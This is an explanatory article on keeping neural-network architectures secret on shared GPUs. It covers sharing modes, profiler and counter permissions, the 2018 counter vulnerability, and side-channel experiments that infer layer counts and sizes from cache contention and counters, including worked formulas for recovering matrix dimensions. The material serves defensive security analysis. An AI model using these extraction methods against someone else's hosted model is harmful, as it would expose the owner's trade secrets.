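# Protecting Proprietary Model Architectures as Trade Secrets on Shared Multi-Tenant Accelerators

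## What tenants share on an accelerator and what an architecture is

Protecting a proprietary model architecture on shared hardware means keeping a neural network's design secret while the network runs on chips that other people also use. These chips are called accelerators and are built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Many companies rent accelerators or use a pool shared by several teams inside one enterprise. The operator runs the hardware and assigns it, and each customer or team using it is a tenant. The model owner is the party whose undisclosed model runs on the accelerator, and a co-tenant is anyone else using the same hardware.

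GPU drivers normally stop a co-tenant from reading the model owner's memory, but the co-tenant can still notice when its own work slows down. Two programs that compete for the same cache delay each other, and the delay depends on what the other program is doing. Security researchers call this kind of unintended signal a side channel.

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret, so an owner who runs an undisclosed design on an accelerator shared with other tenants has reason to ask what those tenants can learn about it.

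### How a model runs on a GPU

Most of what follows concerns NVIDIA's GPUs, which make up about 92% of the accelerator market according to *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). AMD and Intel use similar concepts under other names.

A program that uses a GPU starts on the CPU, also called the host. The CPU copies data into the GPU's memory and launches kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU. One pass through a neural network requires many kernels. One kernel multiplies a layer's input by the layer's weights, another applies a simple function to each result, and then the next layer begins.

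*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes how a CPU program launches a kernel on a GPU. The program specifies how many blocks of threads the kernel needs and how many threads each block contains. The runtime of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, forwards the request to the GPU driver, the software that controls the chip. The driver then sets up the blocks for execution.

The GPU then distributes the blocks across its compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, each block runs on a single SM and in most cases stays there until it finishes. A kernel may have millions of blocks while the chip has only tens or hundreds of SMs, so blocks have to wait for a free SM. Larger matrices generally mean more blocks and a longer wait. A layer's dimensions therefore affect the timing of its kernels, largely regardless of the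 values in the matrices.

Each SM has its own small L1 cache. All the SMs share one larger L2 cache and, behind it, the device memory. *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization* (Elafrou and Thomas Collignon, 2024) describes NVIDIA's H200, which has 132 SMs, a 50 MB L2 cache and 141 GB of device memory that delivers 4.8 terabytes per second. PCIe connects the chip to the host at 128 GB per second, counting both directions, and NVLink connects it to other GPUs at 900 GB per second.

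Device memory is thus about 37 times as fast as the PCIe link, so serving software limits traffic over the link. Jain and colleagues explain that the software copies the weights from the host to the GPU once, when the service starts, and keeps them in device memory for as long as the service runs. Kernels read the weights from device memory again on every pass. For a large model, this moves gigabytes through a 50 MB cache and evicts whatever data another program had left there. Inputs, outputs and launch commands still cross the PCIe link while the service runs.

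### Ways of sharing a GPU

By default, programs take turns on the GPU. Each program runs in a context, which holds its address space and other GPU resources. According to NVIDIA's description of the scheduler, work from different contexts cannot run at the same time. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes how this time slicing works. The driver groups each program's pending commands and keeps the groups on a list. A hardware scheduler cycles through the list, activating one group at a time and giving it the whole GPU for a slice of time. NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how it sets the length of a slice.

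Google Cloud and NVIDIA appear to contradict each other about the isolation that time slicing provides. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, a guide to its service for running containerised programs, says time slicing provides separate address spaces and error isolation but does not limit how much memory each job takes. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says it provides no memory or fault isolation. The companies seem to disagree about faults, but on memory they probably mean different things: one program cannot read another's addresses, yet neither has a reserved share of the memory.

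The Multi-Process Service (MPS) is NVIDIA software that lets several programs run on one GPU at once. Each program keeps an isolated address space, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, but kernels from different programs may run on the same SM. An administrator can cap the portion of the GPU's threads that a program uses, but the cap does not reserve capacity for any program. A fatal fault in one program affects every program on that GPU. MPS normally serves one user at a time, but it has a mode that admits several. NVIDIA tells administrators to make sure they can safely disregard isolation between those users before enabling it. That warning alone makes MPS a poor choice for tenants who do not trust each other.

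Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with its A100 chip in 2020, divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA's MIG guide describes up to seven instances, each with its own SMs and its own path through the memory system. That path includes ports on the crossbar (the switch between the SMs and the L2 cache), a set of L2 banks, the memory controllers and the address lines to the memory chips. The division does not extend to the PCIe bus, the link to the host, which Gu and colleagues name as a component that MIG does not guarantee to protect. *Veiled Pathways*, a study of the parts of a GPU outside its compute cores, lists several shared parts that the vendor's guides omit: the memory clock and the video engines under MPS, and PCIe bandwidth under MIG.

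A virtual GPU (vGPU) is a share of a physical GPU that appears to a virtual machine as its own device. Each vGPU holds a fixed amount of device memory until the operator removes the vGPU. NVIDIA offers three ways to share the compute units. Virtual machines can take turns on the whole chip, each can have its own MIG instance, or, on two of NVIDIA's Blackwell server cards, several can take turns within one MIG instance. A tenant therefore cannot tell from the label "vGPU" on a price list what it shares with other tenants.

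Tenants can also rent whole GPUs in the same server. NVIDIA's (2019) guide to its Fabric Manager software, since updated, describes an H100 server in which four switch chips called NVSwitches connect eight GPUs. An operator who splits this server into two virtual machines with four GPUs each has to partition the switching fabric, according to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*. In its guidance on NVLink partitions, NVIDIA states that each GPU belongs to one partition at a time and that no link serves two partitions. It also advises customers to check whether they need partitions, since the isolation that the job scheduler provides is often enough.

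| Mode | How tenants run | What each has to itself | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | In turns, each on the whole GPU | Address space | SMs and caches in turn; memory capacity; the scheduler; the PCIe link |
| MPS | At the same time | Address space | SMs, L2 cache, memory bandwidth, memory clock, video engines, the PCIe link; fatal faults |
| MIG | At the same time, in separate instances | SMs, L2 banks, memory controllers, a part of device memory | The PCIe link; the board's power and cooling |
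| vGPU, time-sliced | In turns | A fixed amount of device memory | SMs and caches in turn; the scheduler; the PCIe link |
| vGPU, MIG-backed | At the same time | The same as under MIG | The same as under MIG |
| vGPU, time-sliced within MIG | In turns within one instance | A fixed amount of device memory | The instance's SMs and cache with its other users; the PCIe link with everyone |
| Whole GPUs in one server | At the same time, on separate chips | The GPU and all its memory | The host's PCIe and network connections; the NVSwitches; NVLink connections unless the operator partitions them |

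Every mode in the table prevents one tenant from directly addressing another's memory, but tenants still share some hardware in every mode. The modes differ in how much of the hardware tenants still compete for, and many side channels need only that competition. NVIDIA promises that under MIG one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients", but the passage is about predictable performance, which is a weaker property than secrecy. A delay too small to bother a customer can still reveal information to someone who measures it thousands of times.

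### Architecture and weights

An architecture is a model's design. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018), which describes an early attack on models running on CPUs, lists five parts of an architecture: the number of layers, their types, the connections between them, the settings of each layer (such as its number of neurons), and the activation function. The activation function is the simple non-linear step after each layer's multiplication. The weights, which the model learns in training, are the numbers that fill the matrices of this design. Two models can have the same architecture but entirely different weights.

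A rival who obtains the weights and the design needed to run them has the product. The rival can serve the model or adapt it to a new purpose, at a marginal cost that Jain and colleagues describe as negligible. A rival who obtains only the architecture still has to collect data and pay for training, but avoids the search for a good design, which takes a lot of time and computing because many candidates must be trained on the same data and compared. Yan and colleagues also mention the expense of that search, but they say a stolen design often has "high commercial value" because the architecture broadly determines how accurate the model is and how well it performs. They do not measure that value. For language models, where a good deal of design knowledge is public, the valuable secret is likely to be the part of the design that departs from published practice.

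Knowing a model's architecture also helps an attacker carry out other attacks. Yan and colleagues review earlier methods for training an imitation from a model's answers, or for testing whether a given record was in the training data, and find that all of them assume the attacker knows the victim model's architecture. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of side channels, treats architecture, parameters and user inputs as separate targets.

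A model's architecture and its weights differ in size as much as in value. A description of the architecture fits on a page, while the weights of a model with 6.44 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to about 103 billion bits. An error-free channel carrying 1,000 bits per second would need more than three years to transmit those weights, but only seconds to transmit the description. A slow, noisy leak through a shared cache is therefore a plausible threat to an architecture but a far less plausible one to a full set of weights. Attackers who want the weights generally look for a way to read memory or a bus directly.

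### What a trace can and cannot show

A trace is a record of a signal over time, such as the start and end of each kernel. It can reveal a model's design because the design determines the sizes of the matrices. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, the weight matrix has a row for each input neuron and a column for each output neuron. Yan and colleagues could infer the number of these layers from the number of matrix multiplications, and the width of each layer from the size of its matrix.

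Convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, take one more step to work out. Software usually stretches each patch of the image into a column, so a filter of R × R pixels over D channels produces a matrix with D × R² rows. If the previous layer output 64 channels and the next input matrix has 576 rows, then R² = 576 / 64 = 9, and the filter is 3 × 3. The method assumes square filters, since a 2 × 4 filter produces the same number of rows as a 1 × 8 filter. The activation function changes the numbers in a matrix but not its shape, so it can't be inferred from these sizes.

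Language models use the transformer, an architecture that repeats one kind of layer many times. Write L for the number of layers and d for the width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each word or word fragment inside the model. In the standard form, the attention part of a layer, which relates the words to each other, has four matrices of size d × d, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part has two matrices of size d × 4d, or 8d². The whole model then has about

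12 × L × d²

parameters, leaving out the vocabulary tables and some small terms. A model with 32 layers of width 4096 and a model with 128 layers of width 2048 come out exactly equal:

| | L = 32, d = 4096 | L = 128, d = 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.44 billion | 6.44 billion |
| Memory for the weights, at 2 bytes each | 12.9 GB | 12.9 GB |
| Weights in one layer | 403 MB | 101 MB |
| Shortest time to read all weights once on an H200 | 2.7 milliseconds | 2.7 milliseconds |
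| Shortest time to read one layer's weights | 84 microseconds | 21 microseconds |
| Repeats of the layer pattern in one pass | 32 | 128 |

An observer who learns only how much memory the weights occupy cannot tell these two designs apart. The minimum time for a whole pass doesn't help either, because both models have to read the same number of bytes. The vocabulary tables differ in size because they grow with the width, but for a vocabulary of ordinary size the difference is only one or two percent of the total, and working memory easily hides it. An observer who can count repeats can immediately distinguish the design with 32 long repeats from the one with 128 short repeats, and can then use the formula to calculate the width from the count and the total weight size.

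A reading taken once per second averages over hundreds of passes, so it can't show individual layers. To see the layers of the deeper model, an observer needs a signal that has a time resolution of about 20 microseconds or marks each kernel launch separately.

Even an exact layer count leaves much of the design unknown. Attention splits the width into parallel parts called heads, and 32 heads of 128 numbers need the same four matrices as 64 heads of 64. The difference can show only in the kernels that compute the attention itself. The 12 in the formula is also an assumption, and it changes if a designer widens the feed-forward part or shares matrices between heads. An observer who assumes the standard form will therefore compute the wrong width for the designs that are worth hiding. The timing of these dense multiplications also reveals nothing useful about the values of the weights.

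### Identification and reconstruction

Papers on side channels use "model extraction" and "model recovery" for two different kinds of attack. In identification, also called fingerprinting, the attacker runs a list of known models, records a trace of each, and matches the victim's trace against the recordings. In reconstruction, the attacker works out the layers and sizes of a model they have never seen. The "neural network recovery attack" that Kim and colleagues describe is identification, because their classifier picks the victim from 20 models in the PyTorch library.

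Identifying one model from a list of N reveals at most log₂(N) bits, and it reveals that much only if all the models were equally likely beforehand and the identification is always right. For 20 models, the maximum is about 4.3 bits. A classifier that is right 90% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other 19 models, yields about 3.4 bits. Expanding the list to 1,000 models raises the maximum only to about 10 bits.

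The space of possible designs is far larger than a list of public models. Yan and colleagues counted more than 10³⁵ candidates (over 116 bits) for one family of image models, and their attack on a CPU cut the number to 16. This is reconstruction, and it should worry the owner of a secret design. Identification cannot find such a design because it is not on the list. An ordinary classifier will name the listed model that looks most similar, unless the attacker has added a "none of these" option. High accuracy on a list of public models is therefore weak evidence of how well the same signal would expose an unpublished one.

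Identifying a known architecture can still harm the company using it. Many products start from a downloadable public model, which the company then trains further on its own data. This changes the weights but usually not the architecture, so the product launches much the same sequence of kernels as the base model. Gu and colleagues found that different language models launch kernels in different patterns, so the base model is recognisable in principle. A competitor who identified it could start from the same one. An attacker could download it and look for inputs that make it misbehave, in the hope that they work on the product too. In such a case the architecture is already public, and the leaked secret is that the product uses it. A correct match also reveals every detail of the listed design, including those that can't be seen in the trace.

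### Three observers

How much of a trace someone can collect depends on their level of access. A co-tenant runs its own code with an ordinary user's rights. It can time its own kernels and copies and read any monitoring data the operator leaves open to it, but it cannot directly observe the model owner's programs.

The operator controls the host machine and, in a cloud, the hypervisor, the software that divides the machine among tenants. It routinely sees utilisation, memory use and power for every GPU. Without confidential computing, hardware that prevents the operator from reading a workload's memory and traffic, it may be able to read the weights directly and has little need of a side channel. Inside an enterprise, the operator is often another team in the same company.

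A person with physical access to the server can attach instruments to it. A probe on the PCIe link records the data passing between the host and the GPU, and an antenna near the chip picks up its electromagnetic emissions. Mohammadi and colleagues also distinguish physical attacks, which require access to the device, from remote ones, which run entirely in software.

Jain and colleagues classify attackers slightly differently. They group a co-tenant with outside machines that reach the server over a management network, and they treat a tenant whose GPU is on the same NVLink fabric as a separate attacker. For a model owner who rents whole GPUs, the tenant on the same NVLink fabric is the relevant co-tenant.

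The co-tenant is the main subject here because it is the only observer that sharing adds. An owner who rents an entire server still depends on the operator and on anyone who can enter the building, but the owner chose the operator and signed a contract with it. Co-tenants arrive without the owner's knowledge, and the owner usually cannot find out who they are.

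## What profiling and monitoring tools report, and who may read them

NVIDIA supplies developers and operators with several tools that show what a GPU is doing. The most detailed tools record enough to reconstruct almost all of a model's architecture. What a co-tenant can learn therefore depends on whose programs each tool covers and who may run it.

### The tools, from most to least detailed

Nsight Compute examines a program one kernel at a time, reading performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as memory reads or cache misses. CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface, is a library that gives other programs similar access. The chip can't count every kind of event at once, so a full profile runs the same kernel several times and counts different events on each run. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for collecting performance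 data from GPUs in everyday use, puts the slowdown from comprehensive profiling at between 2 and 10 times. Developers can accept that slowdown while tuning a program, but not in a live service.

Nsight Systems records a timeline instead. It shows when the CPU launched each kernel, when the GPU ran it and when data moved between the two. An ordinary user can trace their own program this way without reading any counters. Nsight Systems can also sample counters for the whole GPU, by default 10,000 times a second, but this requires the same permission as Nsight Compute. This mode matters more to a model owner because its counts include everyone's work. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *gpu-metrics-devices fails with "Already under profiling"*, a user without root rights on an A100 got an error message that listed insufficient privilege as a possible cause and linked to the page on counter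 permissions.

At the default rate of 10,000 samples a second, each sample covers 100 microseconds. On an H200, a layer takes at least 84 microseconds in one example design and 21 in the other, so this rate is slightly too slow to separate layers that run at full speed. Layers take longer when the model processes a long prompt, and could then be distinguishable.

The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a tool for operators, reports the activity of the SMs, the device memory and the arithmetic units for each number format, along with the traffic over PCIe and NVLink. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling* guide, DCGM supplies these readings once a second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest. They are averages over the interval, "not a kernel trace". An SM activity of 0.2 over one second could mean that a kernel occupied a fifth of the SMs for the whole second, or all of them for a fifth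 of it. On the H200, even the shortest interval can cover 37 passes through either example design.

The coarsest readings come from nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on the NVML library. It lists each GPU's utilisation, memory use, power draw, temperature and clock speeds, along with the processes running on it and the memory each uses.

| Tool | What it reports | How often | Whose work | Permission |
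|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nsight Compute and CUPTI counters | Memory traffic, cache misses, arithmetic and other counts | For each kernel | The user's own program; some CUPTI modes cover the whole GPU | Counter permission |
| Nsight Systems and CUPTI traces | Name, start and end of each kernel and copy | At each launch | The user's own program | Ordinary access to the GPU |
| Nsight Systems, whole-GPU sampling | Activity of SMs, memory and links | 10,000 times a second by default | Everyone on the GPU | Counter permission |
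| DCGM profiling readings | Average activity of SMs, arithmetic units, memory and links | Once a second by default, every 100 ms at the fastest | Everyone on the GPU, or one MIG instance | Administrator rights for the collecting service |
| nvidia-smi and NVML | Utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, clocks, processes | About once a second | The whole GPU on a bare machine; a virtual machine's own GPU or vGPU from inside it | Ordinary access for most readings |

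### What a full profile of one layer gives away

Take the earlier design with 32 layers of width 4096, and suppose it serves 16 requests at once, producing one word fragment for each. Serving software usually combines three of the attention part's four matrices into one multiplication, so a layer launches roughly these kernels:

| Order | Step | Input | Weight matrix | Weights, at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
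| 1 | Rescale the numbers | 16 × 4096 | | |
| 2 | Prepare the inputs to attention | 16 × 4096 | 4096 × 12,288 | 101 MB |
| 3 | Compute attention | Results of step 2 and stored data from earlier words | | |
| 4 | Combine the heads | 16 × 4096 | 4096 × 4096 | 34 MB |
| 5 | Rescale again | 16 × 4096 | | |
| 6 | Feed-forward part, widening | 16 × 4096 | 4096 × 16,384 | 134 MB |
| 7 | Apply the activation function | 16 × 16,384 | | |
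| 8 | Feed-forward part, narrowing | 16 × 16,384 | 16,384 × 4096 | 134 MB |

The timeline alone shows this sequence repeating 32 times, which gives the number of layers. Kernel names in NVIDIA's matrix libraries typically include the operation and the number format, and the name of the kernel for step 7 may include the activation function. Some attention libraries compile a separate kernel for each head size and put that size in the name. If the head size is 128, the model has 4096 / 128 = 32 heads.

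The counters supply the matrix sizes. Multiplying an n × k input by a k × m weight matrix takes 2nkm arithmetic operations. At 2 bytes per number, the kernel reads about 2km bytes of weights and writes 2nm bytes of results. For step 6, an ideal profile would show 2.15 billion operations, 134 million bytes read and 524,288 bytes written. Then

n = operations / bytes read = 16

m = bytes written / 2n = 16,384

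k = bytes read / 2m = 4096

Real counts are messier because kernels pad small matrices to a convenient size, the L2 cache absorbs some of the traffic, and the input adds about 0.1% to the bytes read. But designers tend to choose round numbers, so an approximate answer is often enough to find the exact one. Compilers can also merge several steps into one kernel with a generic name, which hides the individual steps but usually leaves the repetition visible.

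A saved profile is therefore close to a design document. An owner who attaches one to a bug report, or saves it in a folder that other teams can open, may disclose the architecture without any attack. McDougall and colleagues treat even the order of the kernels as confidential. In their system, the user's machine replaces kernel names with hashes (short codes calculated from the kernel's contents) before sending anything out.

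A co-tenant can't normally obtain such a profile, because it would have to run the model owner's program under its own profiler. At most, it might see counts that cover the whole GPU, or changes in its own counts caused by another program. A published attack led NVIDIA to restrict both.

### The 2018 disclosure

Until 2019, NVIDIA's drivers let ordinary users read the performance counters by default. In October 2018, Hoda Naghibijouybari, Ajaya Neupane, Zhiyun Qian and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh published *Rendered Insecure*, in which they used counters and other signals to spy on web browsing and a neural network. Dark Reading's *New Side-Channel Attacks Target Graphics Processing Units* reported that the researchers, from the University of California, Riverside, had disclosed the flaws to NVIDIA, Intel and AMD.

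NVIDIA (2018) responded on 9 November with a notice promising a new driver. Four days later the flaw appeared in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2018-6260. The entry, NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018), describes a side channel through the performance counters that may expose data an application processes on the GPU. According to the entry, an attacker needs local access and can't use the flaw over a network. This requirement offers little protection on a shared GPU, because every co-tenant already runs code on the machine.

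NVIDIA rated the flaw 2.2 out of 10, or low. OSV's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), an entry in another vulnerability database, lists a score of 5.5, or medium. NVIDIA assumed that the attack is difficult, requires some action by a user and exposes little confidential information. The higher score is based on the assumptions that the attack is easy, requires no user action and exposes a lot. For a model owner, at least the last two of these seem closer to the truth, because a hosted model runs all day without any prompting from the attacker and its architecture may be the most valuable thing on the machine.

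NVIDIA released the fix in stages. Its notes on *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 410.93* announced a new setting that let an administrator restrict access to the counters. NVIDIA's February *Security Bulletin* (2019) listed 418.43 for Linux and 419.17 for Windows among the updated drivers, but it also told customers to take further steps after installing them. The security news site Naked Security also warned that the patch involved several manual steps.

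A Linux machine running driver 418.43 with its original settings probably still let users without administrator rights read the performance counters, because NVIDIA's notes on *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 418.56* list the restriction "by default" among the changes made since 418.43. Many accounts nonetheless date the default restriction to 418.43, and NVIDIA's current help page gives that version as the point from which the restriction affects tools. On Windows, NVIDIA changed the default in a later update to the 418 series, and its *Manage Performance Counters Reference* now describes the counters as off for everyone except administrators.

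### How administrators lift the restriction

Developers who tune models have good reason to ask for access to the counters. According to NVIDIA, when access is restricted, Nsight Compute gives users without administrator rights only an error message. The administrator has to weigh the developers' need against everyone else's secrecy. *Known Issues*, a chapter of NVIDIA's Linux driver manual, says the administrator can "accept the security risk" and open the counters to non-administrators.

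An administrator can run the profiler with elevated rights or change a driver setting that opens the counters to every user. The driver setting is convenient on a research cluster where many people profile their code, but it gives each of them the same access to a GPU that they may be sharing. From the R610 series of drivers, NVIDIA also lets administrators grant access to particular users or groups, and divides it into three permissions:

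- profiling within the user's own context;
- profiling the whole device, which includes the first permission;
- collecting hardware traces for the whole device.

A developer who wants to know why their own kernel is slow should often need permission to profile only their own programs. This reveals much less about other tenants than permission to profile the whole accelerator, but it probably reveals something. For example, a program can count its own cache misses, which rise when another program evicts its data.

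The R610 permissions apply to the whole system, so an administrator can't grant them for one GPU and withhold them for another. They don't give users access to GPUs that they couldn't already use, but under time slicing or MPS a user and a co-tenant share the same GPU. If the older setting opens the counters to everyone, it overrides the finer permissions. An administrator has to check both, because the driver's older status flag doesn't reflect access granted through the new system. NVIDIA plans to remove the older setting in a future release.

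The restriction covers the counters and the GPU's hardware event system, but not most of what nvidia-smi reports. On a time-sliced GPU, an ordinary user can generally read the total memory in use and subtract their own share, and watch utilisation and power rise and fall with another tenant's work. The memory reading gives at best a rough size for the model. Serving software often reserves most of the free memory in advance for working data, in which case the reading reflects the size of the reservation rather than the weights.

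### Inside containers, partitions and virtual machines

Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, share the host's GPU driver. A tenant in an ordinary container can't give itself access to the counters. NVIDIA requires an administrator either to enable them on the host, which can expose them to every container there, or to start the container with extra privileges, which affects only that container. The usual privilege, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, also permits many other administrative operations. Starting with the R565 drivers, a narrower Linux privilege for performance monitoring is enough.

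An administrator can divide a MIG instance into compute instances, which have separate SMs but share the parent's memory. According to NVIDIA's *Special Configurations*, a guide to CUPTI, profiling works normally if one compute instance fills the whole MIG instance. If several share it, CUPTI returns "not a number" for counters on the shared units, but users can still trace their own kernels and read counters for units that nobody else uses. This restriction is sensible because counts from a shared unit would include other tenants' work.

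Despite MIG's separation, all compute instances on a GPU run at the same clock frequencies, so a tenant who can read the frequency sees a value that other tenants can affect. DCGM can report on the whole GPU as well as on individual instances, but its readings go to whoever runs the monitoring service.

On a vGPU, CUPTI's tracing works by default, but the operator has to enable counter profiling for each virtual machine. NVIDIA says vGPU supports CUDA profilers on some GPUs, but NVIDIA (2026) also reports that the profilers have been unable to gather hardware metrics since vGPU release 15.2. The problem was still open in April 2026. It keeps tenants from reading the counters, but an owner shouldn't rely on it, because NVIDIA may fix it in any release.

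According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, a tenant who runs nvidia-smi in a virtual machine sees statistics only for the GPUs or vGPUs assigned to that machine. A co-tenant on the same physical GPU therefore can't read total memory directly, though it might be able to in a container.

A tenant who rents a whole GPU usually controls the driver in its own virtual machine and can give itself every counter permission. Counters within the chip reveal nothing about other tenants, because nobody else is using it, but counters for the links between chips might. NVIDIA's release notes for version 418.197.02 (2021) give NVLink utilisation as an example of a reading that needs administrator rights, which such a tenant has. The *NVBleed* attack on linked GPUs used NVLink counters.

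NVIDIA's H100 disables performance counters in its confidential computing mode, so neither the operator nor the tenant can read them. A separate developer mode turns them back on but lacks the security protections, which makes it unsuitable for a secret model.

### What the operator sees

Restricting the counters to administrators doesn't restrict the operator, who is the administrator. How much the operator sees depends mainly on where the driver runs.

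With vGPUs, the operator can run nvidia-smi from the hypervisor. According to NVIDIA, its summary lists each virtual machine by name with its GPU utilisation. The tool can also report, once a second by default, how much of the physical GPU's compute capacity and memory bandwidth each vGPU is using, and give the same figures for each application along with its process name. A process name can reveal which serving software the tenant uses, or the name of an unannounced product if a developer included it. When the operator passes a whole GPU through to a virtual machine, only the tenant can monitor it with nvidia-smi, although the operator can still measure the server's power draw from outside.

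Operators often collect DCGM readings from every machine and keep them. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) examines a month of readings from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory with 1,792 GPU nodes. The system sampled the counters every 10 seconds, and users could not change the rate. The readings did not include job names, so the researchers matched the time and location of each reading with the job scheduler's records, which gave them usable data on 75,703 jobs.

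They multiplied these activity readings by the chip's maximum speed to estimate how fast each job calculated and moved data. They could then tell whether arithmetic or memory limited a job, and found that memory limited 81% of them. They could also see which number formats a job used, how much memory it filled and how evenly it spread its work over several GPUs. For a commercial model, this information would reveal its approximate size and how its owner runs it, but not its individual layers.

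Inside an enterprise, other teams may see these readings too. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, a guide to its Run:ai software for managing shared clusters, explains how to display SM activity, memory bandwidth and the use of each kind of arithmetic unit. The service that collects these readings needs administrator rights, but dashboard viewers don't, so any team that can open the dashboard can see average readings for other teams' work without permission from the GPU driver.

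Some cloud providers collect such readings by default. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* (2025) warns customers that its standard monitoring can prevent Nsight from working, because on several GPU types only one process at a time can use certain counters. Customers have to pause part of the monitoring before they profile their own programs. They can at least infer from the conflict that someone is already reading the counters.

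An operator who runs the driver can learn much more than DCGM reports. With ordinary containers, every kernel passes through the operator's driver, which can read its binary code. *Penrose* shows that a driver could use this access with little overhead. It identifies an application from a sequence of kernel hashes and samples the counters only occasionally. In tests on real hardware and a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, McDougall and colleagues reported an average slowdown of 0.045%, which a tenant would be unlikely to notice. They designed the system for users who agree to take part, and encrypt the results so that chip designers see only totals. A less scrupulous operator could record the kernel sequence and the code unencrypted, and would learn far more about the application than a fingerprint reveals.

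Moving to a virtual machine with its own GPU and driver removes the operator's easy access to this information, but it doesn't replace confidential computing.

### AMD, Google and AWS

The permission rule and its version numbers apply only to NVIDIA, but Naked Security described the 2018 flaw as affecting all GPU makers, including AMD and Intel. AMD has kernel profilers in ROCm, its programming platform, and a monitoring tool comparable to nvidia-smi. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the Omnia cluster management toolkit, lists compute-unit and memory-controller utilisation among the readings an operator can collect from an AMD GPU. Like DCGM's readings, these are averages over a sampling interval, so they can show how busy a model keeps the chip but cannot reveal the model's layers.

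XProf, Google's profiler for TPUs, profiles programs compiled for the chip as a whole. Its traces can list each operation with its input and output dimensions, so a reader can see the matrix sizes without calculating them from counters. AWS's Neuron tools for Trainium, its own AI chip, include one that records how a compiled model uses the chip's different engines and another that reports utilisation and memory use. Saved profiles from Google's or AWS's tools need the same care as those from Nsight Compute.

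Google and AWS normally rent TPUs and Trainium accelerators by the whole chip, so a co-tenant profiling its own chip finds no other customer's kernels to count. Co-tenants still share the host server and the network, as they do when renting whole GPUs in one server, and the operator monitors both.

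## Experiments that read counters and telemetry

The attack that led NVIDIA to restrict its performance counters recovered only the number of neurons in one layer of a neural network. Later experiments recovered whole sequences of layers or picked the right model from a list of 90. Most of those attackers had access that a co-tenant doesn't normally have today, so the results mainly show what an operator or a co-tenant with extra permissions could learn.

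### The size of one layer

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) ran a spy program on the same GPU as a victim program, a small neural network from Rodinia, a collection of programs for testing accelerators. The network was running back-propagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights. The researchers varied its input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size.

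The spy could read only its own counters, but these included cache misses, which rose whenever the victim evicted the spy's data. A larger input layer changed the amount and pattern of this interference.

Attackers on CPUs often work out which parts of a cache a victim has used. Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered this virtually impossible on a GPU, where thousands of threads compete for small caches and an observer can't tell which thread caused a miss, so they used total counts instead. Their spy program launched a series of kernels that kept the caches, memory and arithmetic units busy, and recorded its counters after each one. The most useful counters included writes to device memory, reads from the memory chips, L2 misses and stalled instructions.

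The researchers summarized each recording with statistics such as its average and spread, and trained classifiers to infer a layer size from them. The best classifier had a precision of 88.6%, meaning that about that share of its answers were right. Its F-measure, which also accounts for the cases it missed, was 86.6%.

The attack identified only one setting. If the sizes doubled at each step, there were 11 of them, so a correct answer gave at most 3.5 bits of information and a random guess would have been right 9% of the time. The classifier had seen every size in training, and the attacker already knew the rest of the design. The researchers' claim that a spy can "reconstruct the internal structure" of a network is much broader than their experiment supports.

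The 2018 study confirmed the leaks on GPUs from three generations but reported results only for a GeForce GTX 745, a cheap desktop card. The Tesla K40, which was also tested, has 15 SMs and a 1.5 MB L2 cache, compared with 132 SMs and 50 MB on an H200. A spy program would have to generate far more traffic to compete for all of an H200's cache, and the 2018 results don't show how well it would work. The spy program and its target also ran at the same time, which MPS allows but ordinary time slicing does not.

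The same researchers also used the amount of free memory on the GPU, which the later restriction on counters didn't cover. A program could request this figure about 16,000 times a second. By watching it change while a browser drew a page, they could tell which of 200 websites the user had opened, with about 90% precision.

Browsers allocate and release memory constantly, but serving software usually reserves it in advance, so a co-tenant who arrives later will probably see almost constant memory use. A co-tenant who is already present when the model loads may see more, because software that allocates memory one matrix at a time exposes each matrix's approximate size.

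### From a series of readings to a series of layers

In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei, Zhang and colleagues recovered the sequence of layers and many of the layers' settings for a multilayer perceptron (a network with only fully connected layers) and two image networks, ZFNet and VGG16. The attacker shared a GPU with the victim by time slicing while the victim trained its model.

Information leaked when the GPU switched between the two programs. After each of the victim's turns, some of the spy's data was no longer in the caches. The spy had to fetch it again, and its counters recorded the extra memory traffic. Mohammadi and colleagues call this context-switch leakage. A convolution over a large image disturbs the caches differently from a short activation step, so the reading after each switch depends on which operation the victim just ran.

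A single reading is hard to interpret, but a series of them can reveal layers. Suppose an attacker collects 20 readings while a victim runs a long convolution, an activation function and another convolution. The attacker has already trained a classifier to recognise the readings that each operation produces, using recordings of networks whose layers are known. The classifier labels each of the 20 readings, and the attacker treats each run of readings with the same label as one layer. Wei and colleagues used LSTMs as classifiers. These neural networks process sequences, so they can take neighbouring readings into account.

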